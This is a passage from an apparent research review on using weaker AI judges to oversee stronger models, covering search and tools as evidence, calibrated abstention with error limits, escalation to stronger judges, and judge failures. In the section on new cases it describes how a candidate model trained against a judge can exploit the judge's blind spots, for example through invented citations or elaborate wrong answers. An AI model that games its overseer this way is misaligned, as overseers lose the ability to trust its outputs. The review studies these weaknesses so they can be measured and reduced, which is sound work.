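Access to the source didn't guarantee useful feedback either. With the source, Gemini's feedback improved performance on HaluEval QA by only about 1 percentage point, while Claude Haiku 4.5's improved it by about 16. On GSM8K, Gemini's feedback lowered accuracy by 2 points even when Gemini could read the problem, while Haiku's raised it by about 6. Both judges had everything they needed to check the arithmetic, so the difference must come from how well they used it.

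### What the comparison can and cannot show

Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions, most with numerical thresholds, before running the relevant experiments, and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met their thresholds, although 50 went in the predicted direction. Their attempts to use information theory to predict which individual cases would benefit most from the source mostly failed, but the broad differences between judges with and without the source held up much better. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm when they were written, but selective reporting is less of a concern because they reported so many failures.

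A bigger limitation is that the judge never had to find the source, so *r*, the chance of getting decisive evidence in the model from the first section, was close to 1. The experiment mainly measured the difference between *u*, the judge's accuracy with that evidence, and *b*, its accuracy without it. If a search found the right document only half of the time and failed searches did no harm, Gemini's balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact would be about 0.69 instead of 0.795. Misleading documents would lower it further.

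The labels in LLM-AggreFact also show whether a particular document supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Suppose the claim is that Ilse Marwick works on operating systems, and the document is a conference program that doesn't mention her. The correct label is "unsupported" even if the claim is true. A judge that knew all about Marwick's career would still have to guess what was in the document. We should therefore expect scores near 0.5 without the document, and those scores don't measure how well a knowledgeable judge could detect false claims from memory.

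These results are good evidence that a judge should see the source when an answer is supposed to follow one, but weaker evidence that a search tool will help a judge decide whether an arbitrary claim is true.

### Adding search and code execution

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A language model first decides which tools suit the answers. One tool checks facts with a version of SAFE, and the others run code or check calculations. The judge reads the results before choosing. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

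One fact-checking test used pairs of long answers, with one to three factual errors inserted into one answer of each pair. GPT-4o with a simple prompt picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time, compared with 81% for the judge with search. But GPT-4o reached 78% without any tools when given a longer prompt that had it write its own answer first. A better prompt could therefore provide most of the apparent benefit of search.

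Findeis and colleagues saw no notable improvement on any of four datasets when they gave GPT-4o web search and code execution without the extra steps. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o also often failed to give its verdict in the required format. This result may be out of date, because GPT-4o is a 2024 model and current models are much better at using tools, but it does show that a model can have search access without being skilled at using it.

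Running code made a much larger difference. On pairs of solutions to competitive programming problems, judges without tools picked the correct solution only 26–42% of the time, worse than guessing. The wrong solutions came from GPT-4, and the judges may have preferred its style. When the judges could run the code, GPT-4o with the longer prompt improved from 38% to 72%, and the much weaker GPT-3.5 improved from 31% to 71%. The gap between them almost disappeared, although the tool itself wrote the tests and drew a conclusion from the results. On simple coding problems, where judges without tools were right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered agreement with the correct choice by up to 9 percentage points.

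The results in mathematics were mixed. On 116 word problems that GPT-4o had previously answered wrongly, judges with tools picked the correct solution only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the longer prompt did better without tools. On RewardMATH, another set of mathematics problems, tools improved GPT-4o's accuracy from 75% to 93% with the simple prompt and from 88% to 93% with the longer one. Code can check a solution's calculations, but it may not show that the solution is based on a misreading of the problem.

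These comparisons change the judge's procedure as well as its access to evidence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the procedure the same and changes only the source of the evidence. Its judge lists the factual differences between two answers, writes questions about them, gathers evidence from either Google or the model's own memory, and scores both answers.

Using Google made the judges slightly worse overall. On the RM-Bench benchmark, search lowered the scores of judges built on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. On the knowledge questions in JudgeBench, the GPT-4o mini judge fell from 68.2% to 60.7%. The Llama judge rose from 52.9% to 55.2%, but both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Peng and colleagues suggest that the search results contained irrelevant or misleading text, but they didn't test this.

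The fact-checking procedure helped even when the judge did no searching. Replacing its steps with a single request for a score lowered the GPT-4o mini judge's accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.1% to 54.0%. Writing down the differences and the relevant facts may help a model use knowledge it already has. If so, a study that compares a careful judge with search to a quick judge without it will overstate the benefit of search.

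### Checking what an agent did

A judge may have to decide whether an AI agent succeeded at a task such as editing a spreadsheet or updating a database. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 records of agents' work on 155 tasks. Judges either read only the record or also used tools to search the web and inspect the files, database or screen the agent left behind. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

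| Task | GPT-5-mini, text only | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, text only | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |

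Tools helped both models on every type of task, by about 13 points on average. GPT-5-mini gained most on the three types of office work, where the judge can open the finished file and look for the requested change. It gained only 5 to 7 points on the web search tasks, where it first has to find the right pages. DeepSeek fits this pattern less well, since it gained 19 points on deep web search.

Tools can make up for a judge's weakness, but not always fully. The best text-only judge, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 75.1. With tools, DeepSeek averaged 77.3 and GPT-5-mini averaged 72.4. Shi and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so the results don't show whether the weaker models would match it if it had tools too.

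We also can't tell much from the scores about how often a judge accepts failed attempts. If half of the agents' attempts succeeded, a judge that accepted every attempt would get an F1 score of about 67 for identifying successes. About half of the attempts in the file and database records succeeded, and GPT-5-mini with tools scored 67.5 and 67.3 on them. F1 ignores correct rejections, so GPT-5-mini may have made better decisions than a judge that accepts everything, but we can't tell from its scores whether it did.

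### When the evidence already contains the verdict

The largest gains appear in a Stanford-led study, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose PolitiFact's rating from six options, ranging from "True" to "Pants on fire", or say that they didn't have enough information. The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings.

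GPT-4o scored 0.26 from memory, 0.76 with web search and 0.90 with a curated collection of texts. Google's models gained nothing from their built-in search. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, fell from 0.32 to 0.27 with search, but reached 0.88 with the curated texts. Letting models reason longer improved their scores by only 0.06 on average. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is access to the right information rather than how models reason about it.

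But the curated texts were summaries of PolitiFact's articles about the claims, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When a program retrieved the three to nine most similar summaries, the one about the claim was among them 96–98% of the time. The model then only had to recognize that summary and copy the verdict. Doing this perfectly would have made a judge right in 96–98% of cases, and GPT-4o was right in about 86%, so copying the verdict could account for the whole gain.

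Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary for general readers, describes the texts as "high-quality, curated evidence" and doesn't mention the attached verdicts. Measuring how well the models weigh evidence would require removing PolitiFact's conclusions or supplying the original documents its fact-checkers used, and the study did neither.

Some of the gain from web search probably also came from looking up existing verdicts. GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses, so the difference between 0.76 and 0.90 may mostly reflect how reliably each system found those verdicts.

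Looking up a verdict is a good way to check a claim that somebody competent has already checked. It could help an overseer with popular rumors, but it wouldn't help with Marwick's paper, because no fact-checker has written about it.

Even when it could see the verdict, the weakest model did badly. Llama 3.2 3B chose the right rating 20% of the time from memory and 43% of the time with three summaries, while the 90-billion-parameter version reached 80% with the same summaries. But GPT-4o mini did almost as well as GPT-4o. A judge evidently needs some basic ability to match a claim to the right text, but beyond that, more ability may add little when the text states the answer.

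The models were also poor at recognizing when the right summary was missing. They were instructed to say they lacked enough information if none of the summaries was relevant, but they often gave a rating anyway, and often withheld one when the right summary was there. This had little effect on the scores because retrieval rarely failed. It would matter much more for a judge that searches for obscure facts.

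### What the gains and losses have in common

To test one explanation, Kumar and colleagues rated 49 types of error by how much of the evidence for each lay outside the answer. For example, a judge can spot a grammatical mistake from the answer alone but needs the source to spot a misquoted price. Seeing the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely inside.

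The correlation between the rating and the gain was 0.65, but it fell to 0.58 without two sets of translations from English, one into German and one into Russian. On those sets, seeing the English original lowered the share of errors the judge found by 7 and 11 percentage points, perhaps because it drew the judge's attention to the meaning and away from mistakes in the translated text.

The tool studies fit this explanation fairly well. Running a program or opening a spreadsheet gives the judge a result it couldn't have gotten from reading the answer. A mathematics problem and its solution already contain everything needed to find the error, so tools help only with the parts a calculation can check. Long factual answers fall in between, because the evidence lies outside the answer but the judge may remember much of it. That would explain why a better prompt helped GPT-4o nearly as much as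 search.

Evidence therefore helps most when it is enough to decide the verdict, the judge reliably receives it, and it adds information missing from both the answer and the judge's memory. Losses often occur because the judge treats material as decisive when it looks relevant but doesn't settle the question, such as another answer's source, a reference summary or a noisy search result. The judge may then do worse than it would from memory.

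On RAGTruth, where the judges had to find the exact errors, the strongest judge gained the most from seeing the source. A weaker judge could gain more from evidence because it knows less to begin with, but it may also be worse at telling decisive evidence from text that merely looks relevant.

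## Can a weak judge's errors about a stronger model be kept below a stated limit?

A weak judge can keep its errors below a stated limit if it is allowed to decline cases it finds hard. The limit then applies only to the verdicts it gives. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah and colleagues tested this with judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters, checking answers from models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The judges' average error rates stayed at or below every limit. But with a 20% limit, even the best judge could rule on only about half of the larger model's answers in two of the four question sets. With a 5% limit, the judges gave almost no verdicts on three of the sets.

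The limit also holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to set it. That assumption is reasonable when the candidate model is fixed, but not when the model is being trained against the judge.

### Judging, searching and abstaining

Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, PopQA and HotpotQA. The candidate models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and the judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Only Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than every judge. Qwen3-8B is smaller than Qwen3-14B and is itself one of the judges.

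The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is true or false. A program reads the probability *p* that the judge gives to "True" and computes the predictive entropy, a measure of how unsure the judge is:

*U* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5. It falls to 0.33 when *p* is 0.9 or 0.1, and to 0.06 when *p* is 0.99 or 0.01. A low value means the judge is sure of its verdict, whether it approves or rejects the answer.

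If the entropy is at or below a threshold *t*₁, the verdict stands. If not, the program runs a web search and asks the judge again with the search results included. The new verdict stands if its entropy is at or below a second threshold, *t*₂. Otherwise the judge abstains.

Suppose both thresholds are 0.3 and the answer includes the claim that Ilse Marwick works on operating systems. The judge, working from memory, gives "True" a probability of 0.6, so the entropy is 0.67 and the program runs a search. If the results include her university page, the probability might rise to 0.95. The entropy is then 0.20 and the verdict stands. If the results are only about other people named Marwick, the probability might be 0.7. The entropy is then 0.61 and the judge abstains.

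Badshah and colleagues limit what they call the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. An accepted verdict is one that stands, whether the judge approved or rejected the answer, so the rate counts both wrong answers that the judge approved and right answers that it rejected.

### From observed errors to a limit

The thresholds come from calibration data, meaning questions and answers for which somebody already knows the correct verdict. Each pair of thresholds accepts some number *m* of these verdicts, of which *w* are wrong. The observed error rate *w*/*m* may be low by luck, so the method uses the Clopper–Pearson upper bound instead. This is the error rate *R*⁺ at which a result as good as the observed one would occur with probability only δ:

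P(Binomial(*m*, *R*⁺) ≤ *w*) = δ

If 20 of 200 accepted verdicts are wrong, the observed error rate is 10%, but with δ = 0.05 the upper bound on the true rate is about 14%. If the true rate were 14.2%, a sample of 200 would contain 20 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time. The thresholds used to accept these verdicts would meet a 20% limit but not a 10% one. To meet a 10% limit, the judge could make at most 12 errors in 200 accepted verdicts. A 5% limit requires at least 59 accepted verdicts, even if none is wrong.

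A threshold chosen by observed error rate alone can miss its target, because the observed rate may be low by luck. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had judges predict which of two summaries people would prefer, and aimed for 90% agreement with people. When they chose GPT-4's threshold this way, it met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A sequence of judges with thresholds based on the upper bound on the error rate met it in 90.8% of splits, close to the theoretical guarantee of 90%.

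Some methods give up part of this protection to get more verdicts. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, describe a judge that compares two answers in both orders and abstains when its averaged preference is too close to even. Their rule requires

*w* − α*m* ≤ −1

where α is the error limit. With 200 accepted verdicts and a 10% limit, it allows 19 errors instead of 12. But the promise is weaker because it holds on average over possible calibration sets. Clopper–Pearson keeps the error rate below the limit for at least 95% of calibration sets, if the thresholds are fixed in advance.

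### What search did for accuracy

Badshah and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy when it had to rule on every case, before they added any thresholds. The table shows the percentage accuracy from memory and then with search.

| Candidate | Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 68 → 79 | 52 → 71 | 47 → 84 | 54 → 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 71 → 84 | 54 → 79 | 44 → 88 | 58 → 76 |
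| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 78 → 86 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 77 → 82 | 63 → 78 | 68 → 88 | 68 → 78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-4B | 75 → 81 | 62 → 69 | 60 → 75 | 63 → 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-8B | 78 → 81 | 63 → 71 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-14B | 78 → 82 | 64 → 72 | 66 → 77 | 67 → 72 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 72 → 78 | 63 → 70 | 64 → 77 | 64 → 68 |

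Search helped every judge on every dataset, but much less when the judged answers came from the stronger model. The average gain was 18 percentage points on the 8B model's answers and 8 points on the 70B model's. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B went from 44% to 88% when judging its own answers, but only from 61% to 77% when judging the 70B model's.

The 44% is worse than chance, probably because the model made the same factual errors as the judge that it had made as the candidate. Search corrects that kind of error well. The 70B model presumably makes fewer errors that a quick search would expose, so its remaining errors are harder to catch. If so, results from judges and candidates of similar size will overstate how much search helps a weaker overseer.

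### How many cases the judges could decide

The next table shows coverage on the 70B model's answers with errors limited to 20%, first from memory alone and then with search as a fallback.

| Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 67% → 98% | 7% → 32% | 5% → 35% | 9% → 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% → 99% | 22% → 47% | 8% → 48% | 27% → 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84% → 100% | 12% → 51% | 15% → 77% | 24% → 53% |
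| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 86% | 2% → 32% | 12% → 77% | 2% → 27% |

The second prompt, with its search results, greatly increased the number of usable verdicts, but no judge covered more than 53% of HotpotQA. The best judge covered 86% of the 8B model's answers to the same questions. The high coverage on TriviaQA is less impressive because most of these judges were already right more than 80% of the time with search and had little need to abstain.

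An error rate of 20% is also high for an overseer. With a 10% limit, coverage of the 70B model's answers was 32–46% on TriviaQA and at most 11% on the other datasets. With a 5% limit, coverage was at most 17% on TriviaQA and at most 1% on the others.

The search results may not account for all of the added coverage. In one control, Badshah and colleagues gave the judge the search prompt but left the space for results empty. With Qwen3-8B judging its own HotpotQA answers under a 20% limit, coverage was 5% from memory, 57% with the empty prompt and 74% with real results, so most of the gain in this test came without any evidence. The 57% figure comes from the paper's table and conflicts with its text, which reports at most 7% for the controls without retrieval. Perhaps the empty prompt made the judge reject answers for which it saw no support, which would often be correct when the candidate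 is weak.

Search can also make a judge less sure. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, retrieval raised the entropy in 14% of cases on PopQA, 20% on TriviaQA, 28% on NQ-Open and 29% on HotpotQA. Badshah and colleagues attribute this to snippets that were only partly relevant or disagreed with one another. The second threshold lets the judge abstain in such cases instead of giving a verdict based on poor results. When Qwen3-8B judged the 70B model on PopQA, fetching nine results instead of three lowered coverage from 48% to 36%.

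Badshah and colleagues obtained a better measure of uncertainty by training a small add-on to the judge to predict whether its verdict was correct. When Qwen3-8B judged itself, this raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44% with a 10% error limit, and on PopQA from zero to 71% with a 5% limit. The judge had evidently been right in many cases where its entropy was too high for the program to accept the verdict. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) tries to improve the uncertainty score by combining several judges.

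But no threshold can help if a judge is equally confident when right and when wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, asked three models whether general chatbot responses contained false statements, without giving them a source. The models were right only 54–56% of the time, but their average confidence was 91–96%. With enough calibration data, such a judge would abstain on nearly everything under the Clopper–Pearson method.

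Confidence can also become less informative as the number of options grows. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, tested whether raising the confidence threshold raised agreement with people. When one 72-billion-parameter judge chose the best summary, the higher threshold gave lower agreement in 14% of the comparisons between thresholds with five candidates and 34% with 20. Random ordering would give 50%. Having the judge pick a shortlist first largely fixed this. However, the two steps' guarantees multiply, so 90% for each gives only 81% overall.

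### What the limit does not cover

A judge can meet a 20% limit on wrong verdicts while accepting more than 20% of wrong answers. If the candidate model were right 85% of the time, a judge that confidently approves everything, like OpenTrust, would meet the limit with full coverage. Badshah and colleagues report coverage and the combined error rate, so their results don't show how many wrong answers the judge approved. The same binomial method could limit false acceptances directly by counting how many of the wrong answers in the calibration data the judge approves, but the data would need to contain enough wrong answers.

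The limit also applies only to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts. Suppose 90% of them concern famous people and are wrong 15% of the time, while 10% concern obscure people like Marwick and are wrong 60% of the time. The overall error rate is 19.5%, which meets a 20% limit. A separate limit for obscure people would need its own calibration data, and correct labels are hardest to get for them.

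The labels came partly from another model. Qwen2.5-7B compared each candidate answer with the dataset's reference answers and decided whether they matched. This is easier than judging without a reference, but the model can still make mistakes. If 3% of the labels for accepted verdicts are wrong, a 20% limit on disagreement with the labels only guarantees a true error rate of at most 23%. The choice of labels also affects coverage. When Qwen3-14B judged the 8B model on NQ-Open with a 15% limit, it could rule on 56% of cases using Qwen2.5-7B's labels, but on none when a correct answer had to match the reference word for word.

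Another weakness is that the method tries many thresholds. The Clopper–Pearson bound has a 5% chance of being too low for any one pair of thresholds chosen in advance. Badshah and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 cases, which can give up to a million pairs, and kept the pair with the highest coverage among those that met the limit. Some pairs will meet the limit by luck, and choosing the one with the highest coverage favors those pairs.

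The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With Qwen3-8B judging itself and a 20% limit, this lowered coverage from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, but lowered it by only 7 points on TriviaQA and not at all on PopQA. The correction is much too strict because neighboring pairs accept almost the same verdicts, so they are not independent chances to pass by luck. Without the correction, the observed error rates still averaged below the limit over 100 random splits. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental result on these datasets and does not provide the mathematical guarantee.

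There are less demanding ways to get a valid guarantee. Jung and colleagues test a single threshold from strictest to most lenient and stop at the first failure, so they don't have to divide the allowed failure probability among the settings tested. With two thresholds, a designer could choose a pair on half of the calibration data and test that pair once on the other half. This leaves fewer labels for the test, which can lower coverage. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B's coverage of its own answers at the 20% limit was 55% with 200 labelled cases and 74% with 1,000.

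### When the new cases are different

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same source. Web search alone could break this assumption because its results change over time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches for TriviaQA and HotpotQA about three months later. The average overlap between the old and new sets of pages was 0.47 for TriviaQA and 0.40 for HotpotQA, where 1 means identical sets. But the old thresholds still kept errors below every limit, and HotpotQA coverage at the 20% limit fell only from 74% to 72%. The guarantees depend less on which pages the search returns than on how often those pages lead the judge to a correct verdict.

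Changing the candidate model is a bigger risk, though it does not always make judges miss their targets. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one set of chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The judges still met their targets more than 90% of the time, but none of the chatbots had been trained against these judges.

Larger changes can push errors above the limit. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) set a 10% error limit for small models that choose among fixed options, then tested them on new topics, new categories and altered lists of options. With their system, errors exceeded the limit in 4 of 27 tests for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and in 6 of 27 for a 4-billion-parameter one. With a simpler confidence score, the smaller model's errors exceeded it in 15 of 27 tests. On two new topics, 30–60% of the smaller model's most confident 5% of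 decisions were wrong, so a stricter confidence threshold can't fix these errors.

Training a candidate model on the judge's verdicts undermines the guarantee, because it pushes the model toward answers that the judge wrongly approves. Suppose a judge rules on 500 of 1,000 calibration answers and makes 25 errors, all of them confident approvals of invented papers attributed to real researchers. Training rewards the approved answers, so the candidate becomes more likely to invent papers. If such answers become five times as common and the number of correct verdicts stays at 475, the judge now rules on 600 of 1,000 answers and gets 125 wrong. Its error rate rises from 5% to 21%. Its coverage also rises, from 50% to 60%, so someone who saw only the coverage might think the judge had improved.

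Li and colleagues tested JEV, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities. Among verdicts with at least 90% confidence, JEV was wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was also the more elaborate one, and 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. A model being judged could therefore cause more confident errors just by writing its wrong answers in more detail.

Recalibrating after each round of training would restore the guarantee for the current version of the candidate, but someone would have to correctly label its new answers each time. Researchers are also working on guarantees that allow for feedback. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) covers systems where each new version depends on past data and also determines what data comes next. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) shows that a guarantee can hold approximately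 once a system and the behavior it causes have nearly settled. The remaining error depends on how far they are from settling and how strongly the behavior responds to the system. A candidate in the middle of training has not settled, and nobody knows in advance how strongly it will respond to a particular judge.

### Where the undecided cases go

Badshah and colleagues mark the undecided cases for human review but did not carry out any. These cases are hard for the judge by design. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B with search was wrong on 31% of the 70B model's answers when it had to rule on all of them, and on about 18% of those it decided under the 20% limit. It would therefore be wrong on roughly 40% of the undecided ones if it had to rule on them, which is not much better than guessing.

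The usual solution is to send these cases to a stronger judge. Li and colleagues kept JEV's confident verdicts and sent the other cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, GPT-6 judged only 31%, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two new sets of tasks where JEV was much weaker, GPT-6 judged 74%. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea during training.

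Escalation helps only if the next judge is right where the first is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that, on the errors JEV was most confident about, other language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Even with more expensive fallback models and the best possible thresholds, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 1.7 points. Escalation among current models therefore mostly saves money and does little to find errors that the best available judge would miss.

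If the candidate is stronger than every available judge, the remaining option is people, who may find the same cases hard. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 90% of annotators agreed with the majority on cases the judges decided, and 82% on those they left undecided. Those were questions of preference, and a person with enough time might do better on a factual question. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that designers should measure how often reviewers succeed, not assume that they will, because required human review can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that AI output can grow faster than the capacity to review it. At 53% coverage, a million answers would leave 470,000 for people to check.

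If nobody can check the cases the judge leaves undecided, a developer still has to decide how to count them. Approving them would let through many of the errors that abstention was meant to stop. Rejecting them would penalize correct answers about people like Marwick, as FactAlign's two labels do, and in training it might teach the candidate to avoid obscure subjects. Leaving them out of training avoids both problems, but the candidate gets no feedback on the questions where its overseer has the least information.

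## Why do judges err with the decisive evidence in front of them?

A judge with decisive evidence can still give the wrong verdict, either because it can't work out what the evidence implies or because it does and then rules against its own conclusion. Suppose the judge has Ilse Marwick's complete list of publications, and the paper that the candidate model named isn't on it. The judge might misread the list, mistaking another paper on memory management for the missing one. Or it might write that the paper isn't listed but still approve the answer because a note in its prompt says that an expert has already checked it.

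Misreading decisive evidence and failing to stand by it both lower *u*, the judge's accuracy when it has that evidence, and more searching doesn't fix either problem. Stronger judges generally misread less, but they aren't reliably better at standing by what they found.

### Checking an answer against its source

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a test with 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with its source text. The judge picks the better of the two by applying four criteria in order. It first checks whether either answer wrongly refuses or wrongly attempts the question, given what the source contains. If that doesn't decide it, the judge compares how faithful the answers are to the source, then how complete they are, then how concise. It sees each pair twice, once in each order, and must be right both times, so guessing would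 score 25%.

The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. The table compares it with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

| What separates the two answers | o1 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| One wrongly refuses to answer | 96.0% | 71.2% |
| One rightly refuses to answer | 48.4% | 22.8% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4% | 45.6% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2% | 42.4% |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4% | 33.2% |
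| Completeness, summaries | 63.7% | 54.2% |
| Conciseness, questions | 15.3% | 11.8% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0% | 29.5% |
| Average | 55.3% | 38.8% |

The average understates how well o1 checked evidence. It includes conciseness, where o1 scored near or below chance, probably because judges tend to prefer longer answers, a preference that has little to do with understanding the source. Without conciseness, o1's average is about 67%. It scored 84.4% at identifying which of two answers to a question was faithful to the source, the closest of these tasks to ordinary fact-checking.

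The low scores on correct refusals are more worrying for judges that search. In these pairs, the source doesn't contain the answer. One response says the answer is missing and the other contains a made-up one, and o1 reliably preferred the first less than half the time. A judge that checks claims about obscure people will often retrieve pages that don't settle the question, and it needs to recognize this.

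Judges also reached some correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Xu, Bansal and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. When they counted only the verdicts based on the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Most of the drop was in judgments of completeness and conciseness, while judgments of faithfulness were usually based on the right criterion.

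The errors don't seem to come from confusing instructions or random variation. Telling the judge exactly which criterion to use helped only slightly. A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and asking one judge ten times rarely helped. Accuracy also fell as sources and answers got longer. On the longest answers, six of the stronger judges averaged 58% with the shortest sources and 21% with the longest. Part of this drop may come from the conciseness problem, since the pairs that test conciseness have the longest answers.

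o1 is a 2024 model, and current models are probably better at this. Small models still struggle. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on part of ContextualJudgeBench, and found them only slightly better than chance. Chance is 50% in their version, because they compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two answers instead of asking it for a verdict twice. This method favors short answers, so it may understate what the models can do. Training one 8-billion-parameter model on other pairs from the benchmark improved its scores on refusal, faithfulness and completeness, which suggests that small judges can learn some of the missing skill.

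Newer judges from the same company can also disagree a lot about the same evidence. In a pilot with 30 cases, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 to find claims in answers that were not in the sources, and Sonnet found many more in the same answers. When Haiku judged, its own answers scored 0.10 higher than another model's, but the two models were indistinguishable when Sonnet judged.

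### Finding one bad step in a long record

A research agent may run dozens of searches before it writes a report, so its judge has to find errors spread over a long record. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting a single failure in an otherwise usable record or report. For example, the agent might misinterpret a search result or leave important evidence out of its report. Two annotators confirmed that each edited version contained the intended failure and the original didn't. The judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

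Judges succeeded when they scored the version with a planted error below the version without it. Among 14 judges, the best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning failures, 54.5% for tool-use failures and 47.5% for final-report failures. Two of these are below the 50% expected from a coin toss, but equal scores count as misses. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning failures, presumably because it gave both versions the same score nearly every time. The test therefore mostly shows that judges fail to notice the planted error, not that they prefer the flawed version.

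Judges did much better on reasoning failures when they scored individual steps instead of the whole record. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37% to 56%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B's from 1% to 20%. The judges could evidently recognize many of these errors once they were looking at the right passage.

Some failures are visible only in the whole record, so judges can miss them when it is split up. Judges were better at noticing that an agent had drifted off topic, or had reflected only superficially on its results, when they read everything together. There is a similar trade-off between checking separate claims and checking whole answers. A judge might need to do both, and a weak judge may find whole answers hard to check however much help it gets with separate claims.

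### What documents can't settle

Documents help most when the verdict depends on a written fact. In mathematics, the error is usually in how one step follows from another. Suppose a proof uses the extreme value theorem to conclude that a continuous function defined for *x* strictly between 0 and 1 must reach a maximum. The judge can look up the theorem and find that it requires a closed interval, one that includes its endpoints, but it still has to notice that "strictly between" excludes them. The conclusion is false for *f*(*x*) = *x*, which gets as close to 1 as you like on this interval but has no maximum.

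The retrieved page contains the rule that the proof violates, but the judge still has to apply that rule to the proof. Writing the proof in a formal language avoids most of this difficulty because a program can check every step. The judge then only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Long arguments outside mathematics are also hard to judge. A judge may confirm each premise with a document and still miss that a word changes meaning halfway through, or that the conclusion needs an unstated premise. The judge won't find a source explaining that the premises fail to support the conclusion unless somebody has already criticized the argument. The planted-failure results fit this, since judges found local errors more easily when someone had split the record for them but needed the whole record to see whether it was coherent.

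A single earlier paper can show that an idea isn't original, but no number of unrelated papers can show that it is. Most ideas also combine existing ones, so the judge has to decide whether the combination is a real advance or an obvious next step, which the earlier papers don't settle.

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested whether retrieval helps with such judgments. They collected highly rated machine-learning conference submissions whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. They compared these with poorly rated submissions whose originality reviewers had disputed, and with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had generated in one attempt. They assumed the generated ideas were less original, and a computer science professor who compared 30 pairs without knowing the sources agreed every time.

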